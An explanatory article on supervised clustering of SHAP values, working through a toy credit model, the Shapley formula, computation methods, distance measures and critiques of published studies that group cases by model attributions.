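# Clustering SHAP Values to Find Cases That a Model Decides in the Same Way

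## SHAP values and clustering: the background

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) splits a single prediction of a machine-learning model into contributions from its features. A feature is one input, such as an applicant's income or a patient's blood pressure, and its SHAP value is the amount by which that input moved the model's output up or down in this case. Cluster analysis, which is much older, sorts objects into groups whose members resemble one another. An analyst who clusters SHAP values groups people by how their incomes or blood pressures affected the prediction, rather than by the incomes or blood pressures themselves. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) proposed this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* under the name "supervised clustering" (the supervision comes from the labels used to train the model). Analysts hope that each group will be a decision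 type, which is a set of cases where the same features make similar contributions to the model's output.

### Black boxes and global rankings

A model is a black box when people cannot tell from its inner workings why it gave a particular output. A linear model is not a black box. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so anyone can read a feature's role off its coefficient. Most models in use today are harder to read. A tree ensemble, for example, adds up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the features. Its parameters can all be inspected, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that it performs far too many operations for anyone to work out from them what a feature does. They also mention that this matters outside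 research, in part because US credit law requires lenders to send rejected applicants notices of adverse action, which explain why they were rejected.

A common first step is to rank the features for the model as a whole. One way is to shuffle a single feature's values among the cases and measure how much the model's error grows. This produces one ranking for everybody, which can mislead about individuals. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues fitted a model of twenty-year mortality to health records of 9,932 people. Age was the most important feature overall. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority with high readings, so averaging over everyone dilutes that effect. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found the same pattern with many medical tests, which can rank low overall but be extremely important for particular people.

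A toy credit model shows the problem in miniature. The model starts from zero, adds 2 points if an applicant's debt ratio exceeds 0.5, and adds 3 points if the applicant has at least 2 missed payments. The lender refuses anyone with 1.5 points or more. Four people apply:

- A has a debt ratio of 0.90 and no missed payments.
- B has a debt ratio of 0.55 and no missed payments.
- C has a debt ratio of 0.45 and no missed payments.
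- D has a debt ratio of 0.10 and 3 missed payments.

Their scores are 2, 2, 0 and 3, so the lender accepts C and refuses everyone else. Any sensible global ranking puts missed payments first, since they are worth 3 points and the debt ratio only 2. But A and B have never missed a payment. The lender refused them because of their debt ratios, and the ranking doesn't show this.

### The Shapley formula

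Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. Each employee's share is the average increase in profit when that employee joins a group of the others, calculated over every possible group. SHAP treats the features as the employees and the model's output for one case as the profit.

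In symbols, let $N$ be the set of all $p$ features. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ runs over every subset of features that leaves out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in it, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in that output when feature $i$ is also known. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the features are learned one at a time in random order. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is therefore the change from learning $i$, averaged over all possible orders.

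The analyst needs a reference data set to average over. Suppose that in the credit example half the reference population has a debt ratio above 0.5, half has at least 2 missed payments, and the two features are independent. If we know nothing about an applicant, the average score is half of 2 plus half of 3, which is 2.5. This is the baseline, $v(\varnothing)$, and every SHAP value measures a movement away from it.

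Now take applicant A, with a high debt ratio and no missed payments. There are four values of $v$ to work out:

- Nothing known: $v(\varnothing) = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5$.
- Only the debt ratio known: $v(\{\text{debt}\}) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5$.
- Only the missed payments known: $v(\{\text{missed}\}) = 1 + 0 = 1$.
- Both known: $v(\{\text{debt}, \text{missed}\}) = 2 + 0 = 2$.

Two features can be ordered in two ways, and each order has a weight of ½. The debt ratio raises the average from 2.5 to 3.5 when it comes first and from 1 to 2 when it comes second. Both changes are 1, so its SHAP value is 1. The missed payments lower the average from 2.5 to 1 when they come first and from 3.5 to 2 when they come second. Both changes are −1.5, so their SHAP value is −1.5. A's attribution vector, the list of A's SHAP values in a fixed order of features, is (1, −1.5).

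There is a shortcut for a model like this one, which simply adds up separate terms. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that for a linear model with independent features each SHAP value is the coefficient times the distance of the feature from its average. A trips the debt condition (1, against an average of 0.5) and the condition is worth 2 points, so the SHAP value is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The same arithmetic gives the other three applicants:

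| Applicant | Debt ratio | Missed payments | SHAP value, debt ratio | SHAP value, missed payments | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 2 | refused |
| B | 0.55 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 2 | refused |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | accepted |
| D | 0.10 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 3 | refused |

In every row the baseline plus the two SHAP values equals the score. For D, 2.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 3. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy:

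$$f(x) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i$$

Local accuracy means that the values in a SHAP vector add up to the prediction's distance from the baseline, not from the lender's cut-off. Applicant A's two SHAP values sum to −0.5, so A scores better than average, but the lender still refuses A because the average applicant in this population is well over the cut-off.

The order of the features doesn't matter in the credit model, because the two conditions contribute separately, but it does matter when features interact. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues use a small disease model that gives a risk of 80 to someone with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the baseline is 20. Learning about the fever first raises the average to 40, and learning about the cough then raises it to 80, so the fever is credited with 20 and the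 cough with 40. In the opposite order, the amounts are swapped. Averaging over both orders gives each symptom 30. The researchers also asked 34 people online how they would divide the 60 points above the baseline, and an equal split was the most popular answer.

Lundberg and Lee justified this formula by proving that, among methods that write a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature, only the Shapley formula combines local accuracy with missingness and consistency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution does not fall. The proof takes $v$ as given, so someone still has to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. There is a separate dispute over whether the resulting numbers should be called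 the model's reasons.

The choice of reference data alone can change a vector. Suppose the lender compares A only with people who have fewer than 2 missed payments, and half of them still have a high debt ratio. The baseline drops to 1 and A's vector becomes (1, 0). Missed payments previously had the larger value and now have a value of 0, although neither A nor the model has changed. Chen and colleagues give a starker example that uses a single all-zero input as the reference data. In a linear model with gender as a feature, a man gets an attribution of 0 for gender if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1, even though the two models are equivalent.

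When features are correlated, an analyst must also choose how to fill in the unknown ones. The values can be typical of people who resemble the applicant on the known features, or they can be drawn from the whole reference set. Using similar people spreads credit among correlated features, including ones that the model never uses. Using the whole set avoids this but can produce combinations that rarely occur in reality. In the credit example the features are independent, so both choices give the same vectors.

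### Computing the values

The formula runs over every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so 30 features give more than a billion. This rules out direct calculation for most models, and the alternative depends on the kind of model.

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues described in 2018, is a fast and exact method for tree ensembles. A tree has a limited number of leaves, the end points that hold its output values, and many subsets of features lead to the same leaf, so TreeSHAP doesn't have to run the tree once per subset. It passes down the tree and tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and a depth of at most $D$, this cuts the work from the order of $TL2^p$ to the order of $TLD^2$, which is no longer exponential in the number of features, $p$. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to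 explain an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features.

TreeSHAP comes in two versions. The path-dependent version handles an unknown feature by following both branches of a split and weighting them by how many training cases went each way. The other version fills in values from an explicit background data set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes the path-dependent version as the most widely used because it is efficient, though it can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function. Speed is becoming a weaker reason to choose the path-dependent version. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) computed the background version for 3 million rows, with 5 million background rows and 127 features, in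 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

Other models, neural networks among them, usually call for sampling. Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, needs nothing from a model except its outputs. It draws a sample of feature subsets, and for each one it keeps the case's own values for the features in the subset, fills in the rest from reference data and records the output. Then it fits a linear regression that predicts those outputs from which features were present. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. What makes this work is the weight that the regression gives to a subset of size $s$:

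$$\pi(s) = \frac{p-1}{\binom{p}{s}\,s\,(p-s)}$$

Subsets with almost no features or almost all of them get the largest weights, because they show most clearly what one feature does alone or what changes when it is removed. At $s = 0$ and $s = p$ the weight is infinite, which forces the regression to match the baseline and the prediction exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression over all the subsets returns the exact Shapley values.

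SHAP values computed from only a sample of subsets are estimates, which converge on the exact values as the sample grows, as *Shapley Values* (2025) explains. Convergence can be slow. For records of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimated in 2019 that sampling would need almost two days of processor time to reduce the noise to a low level. Better estimators now exist. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for interactions between features to Kernel SHAP's regression and reports smaller errors. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact values or guaranteed bounds for some neural networks on tabular data, but it requires much more computation than an estimator.

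This noise is a problem for clustering because the algorithm can't distinguish it from real differences between cases. TreeSHAP gives applicants A and B identical vectors every time, but Kernel SHAP with too few samples can place two cases with the same true vector some distance apart.

### From a table of SHAP values to clusters

Computing SHAP values for $n$ cases with $p$ features gives a table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. Each row is the attribution vector of one case, and each column holds one feature's contributions across all cases. Every entry is in the unit of the model's output, here points on the credit score, whereas the original features (a debt ratio and a count of missed payments) had no common unit. The table does not directly show the features' own values. For example, A's debt ratio of 0.90 and B's of 0.55 both have a SHAP value of 1.

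A clustering algorithm treats each row in a table of SHAP values as a point. With two features the points lie on a plane, and with $p$ features they lie in a $p$-dimensional space called the attribution space. The algorithm starts without predefined groups or any record of which case belongs to which group. It needs a distance, which measures how far apart two points are, and a rule for turning distances into groups.

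In ordinary straight-line distance, A and B are 0 apart. C is 2 away from both because its vector differs from theirs only in the first entry (−1 instead of 1). D is 3 away from C and about 3.6 from A and B. A simple clustering rule links any two applicants whose distance is at most some threshold, and groups everyone who is connected through links. A threshold of 1 gives the groups {A, B}, {C} and {D}. At 2.5, C joins A and B. At 3.2, D is linked to C, so all four applicants form one group.

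Clustering algorithms differ mainly in this rule. Some merge groups step by step, some place a fixed number of centres and assign each point to the nearest, and some find dense regions and leave out the points outside them. All of them require a choice like the threshold, and the choice matters even with four applicants. At a threshold of 1, C, the only accepted applicant, is kept apart from the refused ones, but at 2.5, C shares a group with A and B, whom the lender refused.

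## Grouping by reasons, by inputs and by predictions

A lender could sort the four credit applicants by their inputs, by what happened to them, or by their attribution vectors. Each comparison gives different groups:

| What the lender compares | Groups |
|---|---|
| Inputs, linking people at most 0.2 apart | {B, C}, {A}, {D} |
| Outcome | {A, B, D}, {C} |
| Attribution vectors, linking people at most 1 apart | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |

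B and C have similar inputs, with debt ratios of 0.55 and 0.45 and no missed payments. But the model's threshold of 0.5 falls between their ratios, so their SHAP vectors differ and only C gets the loan. A's debt ratio is much higher than B's, but the model treats all ratios above 0.5 alike, so their vectors are identical. Sorting by outcome puts D with A and B, but the lender refused A and B for their debts and D for missed payments, so advice to pay bills on time would not help A, who already does.

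{A, B} is a decision type: the same features make similar contributions to both outputs. To make "similar" exact, an analyst picks a distance and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and requires that

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every two cases $x$ and $x'$ in the group, where $\phi(x)$ is the attribution vector of $x$. A and B meet this condition even at $\varepsilon = 0$. The vectors must come from the same model and the same reference data, since changing either one can change them. The condition doesn't mention the inputs, so members of a decision type can be very different people.

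This happens with real patients too. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, trained a model on 39 features of 2,422 people to distinguish normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. In the raw data, the people with normal cognition formed two groups, depending on how many copies they carried of a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's. In the SHAP values, the two groups formed a single cluster, because the gene contributed about equally to the predictions for both. That single cluster suits someone studying the model, but someone studying the gene would want to keep the two groups apart.

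### Where supervised clustering comes from

The idea of grouping cases by their explanations is older than its name. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) explained the predictions of a model that uses census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They drew each explanation as a strip of red and blue bars and placed many strips side by side, ordered by similarity. They noticed from the picture that marital status was the strongest predictor, and suspected that many people had reported a joint income.

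A year later, in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) called clustering by SHAP values "supervised clustering" and applied it to disease subtyping, the search for groups of patients whose illness has similar mechanisms. They trained a tree ensemble to predict a cognitive test score for 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study from 200 features that summarised gene activity. They then computed SHAP values for every participant and clustered the participants hierarchically by these values, merging groups step by step until only one was left.

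To judge the result, they predicted each person's test score by the average score of that person's group and computed $R^2$, the share of the variance in scores that these averages explain. $R^2$ is 1 when each of the 518 people is in a separate group and 0 when everyone is in one group. As groups are merged, it falls more slowly if the groups separate high scores from low ones. Clustering the gene features directly did no better than merging people at random. Clustering an older kind of attribution, which credits features only along the path a case takes through each tree, did significantly better, and clustering SHAP values did better still.

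The 2018 paper with Erion brought the method to a wider audience, with a clustering of 2,000 people from the census data. In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues called the new space an "explanation space" and reported groups of people with a similar risk of death for similar reasons. The SHAP software library now includes the method. According to its documentation, the default ordering in SHAP's *heatmap plot* groups cases with "the same model output for the same reason". The same page shows how to order cases by the sum of their SHAP values, which, by local accuracy, orders them by prediction. A user can therefore see where grouping by reasons differs from grouping by predictions.

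### Two methods that sound the same

Some methods cluster features instead of cases. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025) starts from the same table of attributions but compares its columns. Each feature is a node in a network, and two features are strongly linked if they tend to contribute together across many cases. An algorithm then looks for tightly linked groups of features, which Moradi calls Modules of Influence. These can help an auditor find redundant inputs, or inputs that stand in for a protected attribute such as race. In the credit example, the method could show the lender whether the debt ratio and missed payments belong together, but it would not group the applicants.

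The SHAP library also has a function for "feature clustering". It trains models on the input features, without using attributions, and groups two features if a model could use either one and be equally accurate.

The other source of confusion is research that uses SHAP to explain clusters already found in the raw data. Ofek and Somech (2024), in *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer*, point out that SHAP needs a predictive model to explain, and a clustering of raw data doesn't come with one. The analyst therefore has to train a separate model to predict each case's cluster, then combine the SHAP explanations of the cases in each cluster. *EXALT* (2025) describes a system that works this way. Ofek and Somech instead search for short rules, such as an age between 16 and 35 together with a certain range of schooling, and report that these rules describe clusters better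 than the combined explanations do.

Suppose the lender clusters the applicants' inputs and gets the group {B, C}. SHAP values for a model of cluster membership might show that a middling debt ratio is typical of this group. They would not explain why B was refused and C accepted, because the analysis does not use the lender's credit model. Supervised clustering first computes SHAP values for the credit model, then groups the applicants by those values.

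### The argument from units

Lundberg and Lee's main argument in 2017 for clustering attributions was that features can have different units. If one feature is in dollars and another is in metres, any distance between two cases has to treat some number of dollars as equal to a metre, and the data provide no basis for choosing that number.

The credit example has this problem. With debt ratios written as fractions, C is 0.45 away from A and about 3 away from D, who has missed three payments. If the lender writes the same ratios as percentages, C is 45 away from A and about 35 away from D, so C is now closer to D, although no one's finances have changed. The attribution vectors stay the same, because the model's threshold moves from 0.5 to 50. The attributions for both features are also in the same unit, points on the credit score, so a difference of one point means the same for either feature.

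Analysts often rescale every feature to the same spread to deal with differing units, but then a feature with no bearing on the outcome counts as much as one that matters a great deal. Lundberg and colleagues' second argument, in 2019, was that clustering raw data gives no indication of which features are relevant to a given outcome. SHAP values weight each feature by how much it moves the model's output, so a feature that moves the output by 3 points can separate two cases by 3 points. If the model never uses a feature, its SHAP value should be 0 for every case, and it has no effect on the clustering.

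Whether an input that the model doesn't use drops out of the SHAP values depends on how the analyst fills in unknown features. Suppose the application form also asks about overdrafts, the model doesn't use the answer, and the people with overdrafts in the reference population are exactly those with a debt ratio above 0.5. If the analyst draws unknown values from the whole reference set, independently of the known ones, knowing the overdraft answer never changes the average output. Its SHAP value is therefore 0, and A's vector is (1, −1.5, 0), with the overdraft last.

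Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP values by averaging over people who match the applicant on the known features, and treated independence between features as an optional shortcut. Under that definition, learning that A has an overdraft reveals that A's debt ratio is high. Whichever of the two features is added first therefore gets the full point, and averaging over the possible orders gives each feature half. A's vector becomes (0.5, −1.5, 0.5), and the vector for C, who has no overdraft, becomes (−0.5, −1.5, −0.5). The distance between A and C shrinks from 2 to about 1.4, while C and D are still 3 apart. The overdraft question changes the distance between A and C even though the model doesn't use it, and with a suitable threshold it would also change the groups.

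Lundberg and Lee made their claim about tree ensembles, and the algorithm they used, path-dependent TreeSHAP, doesn't have this problem. It changes the average output only where a tree splits on a feature, so a feature that no tree splits on always gets a SHAP value of 0. With other estimators, the analyst needs to check whether unused features affect the clusters.

### Close vectors force close predictions

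Local accuracy has a direct consequence for clustering. Take two cases, $x$ and $x'$, and explain them with the same model and baseline. If we write out local accuracy for each case and subtract one equation from the other, the baseline cancels:

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \bigl[\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is a sum of $p$ numbers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of such a sum is at most $\sqrt{p}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, and that square root is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. So

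$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \sqrt{p}\,\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert$$

For C and D the distance is 3, so the bound is $\sqrt{2} \times 3 \approx 4.2$, and their scores differ by 3. With ten features, the predictions for two cases whose vectors are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.32. The difference equals the bound only when every feature's contribution differs by the same amount in the same direction. If the vectors differ in only $k$ of the features, $\sqrt{k}$ can replace $\sqrt{p}$.

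The bound applies to the model's output, not to decisions based on it. Two applicants with almost identical vectors can still fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, so only one gets the loan.

It also works in only one direction. Suppose the lender changes the penalty for missed payments from 3 points to 2. The baseline becomes 2, and A and D now both score 2, but A's SHAP vector is (1, −1) and D's is (−1, 1), so the vectors are about 2.8 apart. In general, a prediction fixes only the sum of the SHAP values, and many different vectors have the same sum.

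Lin and Fukuyama found two clusters among their Alzheimer's patients that had almost identical average predictions for different reasons. In one cluster, a dementia rating based on interviews with the patient and a carer contributed an average of 1.91 towards a prediction of Alzheimer's, and a short test of mental function contributed 0.22. In the other, the rating contributed 0.57 and the test 1.21. Grouping these patients by prediction would have hidden this difference.

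The bound guarantees that the members of a tight cluster have similar predictions, so this similarity is not evidence that the clustering has worked. The predictions would be similar even if the attributions were useless. For example, a method could attribute each prediction entirely to the first feature and give every other feature 0. This method satisfies local accuracy, and clustering its vectors is the same as clustering the predictions. The members of each cluster would have very similar predictions, but the clusters would not show which features mattered.

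This weakens one of the early results. In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the model's output their clusters explained, and SHAP values did better than the older path-based attributions on both data sets. The comparison is reasonably fair because both methods satisfy local accuracy. But the made-up method that credits everything to the first feature would probably have beaten them both, so a high score on this measure can't show that the groups share reasons.

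The 2017 experiment is better in this respect because it used the participants' real test scores, and the bound doesn't guarantee anything about those. Still, the SHAP clusters had an advantage over the clusters of raw gene data, because the model behind them had learned from test scores. Lundberg and Lee also don't mention holding any participants out of training, and a model usually fits the people it was trained on better than new ones. The result is good evidence that the labels helped, but much weaker evidence that the people in each group were ill for the same reason.

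### A test with a known answer

A stronger test would use cases that get the same prediction by different routes, with the routes known in advance. Lin and Fukuyama built one in their 2025 paper. They drew 1,500 points with 10 features each, every feature spread evenly between −5 and 5, and assigned each point to one of three classes using two scores:

$$f_1 = 4\,(x_1x_2 + x_1 + x_2) + r_1$$

$$f_2 = 4\,(x_1x_2 - x_1 - x_2) + r_2$$

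$r_1$ and $r_2$ are different weighted sums of the other eight features, $x_3$ to $x_{10}$. The weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so these eight features usually matter much less than the first two. The third class has a fixed score of 0. The probability of each class is proportional to $e$ raised to its score, and Lin and Fukuyama drew the labels from these probabilities.

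A few points show how this works, with the last eight features set to 0:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 12 | first |
| −3 | −3 | 12 | 60 | second |
| 3 | −3 | −36 | −36 | third |
| −3 | 3 | −36 | −36 | third |

Points with two positive values mostly go to the first class, and points with two negative values mostly go to the second. Points can reach the third class in two ways, with a positive $x_1$ and a negative $x_2$ or with a negative $x_1$ and a positive $x_2$. The signs are a less reliable guide when either value is near zero. For example, at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = -0.5$, $f_1$ is 4 and the first class is the most likely, even though the signs differ.

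Lin and Fukuyama trained an XGBoost model, a kind of tree ensemble, which classified 90% of 450 held-out points correctly. Each of the 10 features has a SHAP value for each of the three classes, so a point's attribution vector has 30 entries. To keep the SHAP values from reflecting noise in the training data, they computed each point's values with models that had not been trained on that point, repeated this with different splits of the data and averaged the results.

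UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions, showed no meaningful clusters in the raw data. In the SHAP values, the density-based method HDBSCAN found four clusters. One contained the points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, and another the points where both are negative. The other two corresponded to the two ways a point can fall into the third class. Their average predictions were nearly the same, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ contributed differently to them.

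The main result is the split inside the third class, which the predictions alone could not have produced. It matches the routes that Lin and Fukuyama had built in. Finding only three groups would have been unsurprising, because there are three classes and close vectors force close predictions. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) later repeated the experiment with three kinds of model and stresses that the routes are in the rule that assigns the classes, not in the raw data.

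The comparison with raw data favored SHAP values, though, because the features were spread evenly by design and so contained no clusters. A harder test would have been to take only the points that the model puts in the third class and cluster their inputs. Those points mostly lie in two opposite corners of the plane formed by $x_1$ and $x_2$, so an analyst who knew to look at those two features could separate them without SHAP values. SHAP values supply that knowledge by giving the other eight features little weight. Lin and Fukuyama didn't run this comparison, so their results don't show how much worse input clustering does without it.

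The number of clusters also depended partly on the choice of setting. With a finer setting, the group with two positive values split in two. The new groups had very similar explanations and differed mainly in the ninth feature, which was strongly negative on average in one and slightly positive in the other. Lin and Fukuyama think this shows that the method can pick up a minor feature without losing the main pattern. That seems right, since the ninth feature does have a small effect on the classes. But the simulation therefore has four decision types at one setting and five at another, and both counts describe the same model correctly.

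## How to measure the similarity of two attribution vectors

Whether two cases belong to the same decision type depends on how the analyst measures the distance between their attribution vectors. Suppose the credit model's contributions can vary in size. Applicant A still has the vector (1, −1.5), and a fifth applicant, E, has (2, −3). For both, debts raise the score and a clean payment record lowers it by one and a half times as much, but each effect is twice as large for E. An analyst looking for the same pattern of reasons would group A and E together, while one who also cares how strongly each reason counted might separate them.

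### Size and direction

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance from the earlier examples. For two attribution vectors $\phi$ and $\psi$ it is

$$d_E(\phi, \psi) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{p} (\phi_i - \psi_i)^2}$$

A and E are $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 1.80$ apart, almost as far as A is from C, whose debt ratio pushes the score in the opposite direction.

Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors:

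$$d_C(\phi, \psi) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \phi_i \psi_i}{\lVert \phi \rVert \, \lVert \psi \rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The dot product of A and E is 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, and the product of their lengths is also 6.5, so the distance between them is 1 − 6.5/6.5 = 0.

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
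|---|---|---|
| A and E | 1.80 | 0 |
| A and C | 2.00 | 0.62 |
| C and D | 3.00 | 1.38 |
| A and D | 3.61 | 2.00 |

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) uses cosine distance to compare explanations from repeated training runs, on the grounds that direction, not overall scale, reflects the logic of an explanation. It first rescales every vector to length 1. For such vectors, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so an analyst can get the same effect with software that only offers Euclidean distance.

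Because cosine distance ignores length, two vectors can be close even when their predictions are not. For example, (1, 1.5) and (2, 3) have a cosine distance of 0, but their predictions differ by 2.5 points. Cosine distance is also unreliable for cases near the baseline. The vectors (0.02, 0.01) and (0.01, −0.02) are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1, although no feature had much effect in either case and the difference could easily be sampling noise.

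A less obvious problem is that cosine distance depends more on the reference data than Euclidean distance does. If the lender compares A and C only with people who have fewer than 2 missed payments, their vectors become (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The Euclidean distance between them is still 2, but the cosine distance rises from 0.62 to 2.

The Euclidean distance stays the same because the credit model adds up its terms. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) proves a result of this kind for the weighted naive Bayes classifier, which adds up one term per feature to get the log-odds of a class (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the alternative). Each Shapley value is the feature's term minus the average of that term over the reference population. Subtracting one case's values from another's cancels the averages, so the distance between two Shapley vectors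 equals the distance between the vectors of the model's own terms. When features interact, the averages may not cancel, and Euclidean distances can then depend on the reference data too.

Lemaire and Clérot mainly use a third distance, the $\ell_1$ distance, which adds up the absolute differences. It gives a simpler guarantee about predictions than Euclidean distance, because two predictions cannot differ by more than the $\ell_1$ distance between their vectors, however many features there are.

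### Comparing rankings

Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, treat an attribution vector as a ranking of the features by importance. Their method has three steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every attribution and divide by the total, so that each case has a set of shares that add up to 1. A's shares are 0.4 for the debt ratio and 0.6 for missed payments.
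2. Rank the features by share and compute a rank distance between every two cases.
3. Group the cases by k-medoids. The algorithm starts from $K$ randomly chosen cases, called medoids, and assigns every other case to the nearest one. It then replaces each medoid with the group member that has the smallest total distance to the rest, and repeats until the groups settle. Each final medoid serves as the explanation for its group.

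One rank distance is a weighted form of Kendall's tau. Each pair of features that is ranked in opposite orders in the two cases adds $w_i w_j$ to the distance, where $w_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total attribution in one case times its share in the other. Pairs ranked in the same order add nothing.

Suppose one case has shares of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A second case with (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) swaps the top two features, so both features have a weight of 0.18 and the distance is 0.0324. A third case with (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) swaps the bottom two, and its distance from the first case is 0.0009. The weights are needed because a model may rank unimportant features more or less at random, as *Can we Agree?* (2023) points out. The other distance, a weighted form of Spearman's rho, multiplies each feature's weight by the squared difference between its two ranks and sums the results. Ibrahim and colleagues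 recommend it for large data sets because it is faster.

Rank distances compare the order of features and can miss large differences in size. Shares of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) have the same order, so the Kendall distance between them is 0, even though one case depends on two features and the other almost entirely on one. Shares of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are almost identical but have a distance of 0.062. Ibrahim and colleagues claim that their measure is a proper metric, but these numbers contradict that. In a metric, a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, but going from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) through (0.99, 0.01) totals only 0.002. K-medoids still runs on such distances, but two cases can both be very close to a medoid and much further from each other.

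Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which only feature A predicted the class for half the cases and only feature B for the other half. With attributions from LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, the method divided 2,000 test cases into a group of 953 with 93% of the importance on A and one of 1,047 with 95% on B. This is close to the true split, but the test was easy. Both features lay between 0 and 2 in one half of the data and between 3 and 5 in the other, so clustering the raw inputs would have found the same groups. The result also depended on the attribution method. With integrated gradients, which measures each feature's effect along a path from a reference input, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members.

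### Preparing the table

One choice an analyst makes before computing any distance is whether to keep the signs of the SHAP values. Ibrahim and colleagues drop them because they want to know how much a feature matters, not which way it pushes. In the credit example, dropping the signs gives A, B, C, D and E the same shares of 0.4 and 0.6, so any distance between those shares is 0, even though the lender accepted C, and refused D for missed payments that the others don't have. Absolute values can show which features the model relies on for each person, but not whether those features count for or against a decision.

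Another choice is the scale of the output. Many classifiers compute log-odds and then convert them to a probability, and Lin and Fukuyama describe SHAP values for two-class models in log-odds. A rise from 0 to 2 in log-odds moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but a rise from 4 to 6 moves it only from 0.982 to 0.998. Clustering in log-odds can therefore separate cases to which the model assigns almost the same probability. That may be useful for studying how the model works, but someone who acts on the probabilities would probably prefer SHAP values for the probability. These must be computed separately, because converting log-odds attributions one by one would break local accuracy.

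SHAP values already share a unit, which was Lundberg and Lee's main argument for clustering them. Many analysts also z-score the table out of habit, subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes that shared unit. In the original credit population, the SHAP values are ±1 for the debt ratio and ±1.5 for missed payments. After z-scoring, both are ±1, so C is as far from D as from A, and missed payments no longer affect the distance more than the debt ratio does. A feature whose SHAP values were only ±0.01 would also become ±1 and affect the distance just as much.

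In *Machine learning-driven decision support for antibiotic optimization in typhoid fever*, Ssemuyiga, Saru and Aleshinloye (2026) trained three models and clustered patients by their SHAP values. The models predicted whether treatment would succeed, whether a patient was likely to have typhoid, and a score that stands in for antibiotic resistance. The researchers joined each patient's three SHAP vectors end to end, z-scored the columns and used k-means, a centre-based method, to form five groups. Some rescaling made sense because the resistance score and the outputs of the two classifiers have no common unit. But z-scoring every column also gives the weakest feature in each model the same spread as the strongest. Dividing each model's columns by a single number for that model would have put the three models on a similar scale and kept the relative sizes of the features within each.

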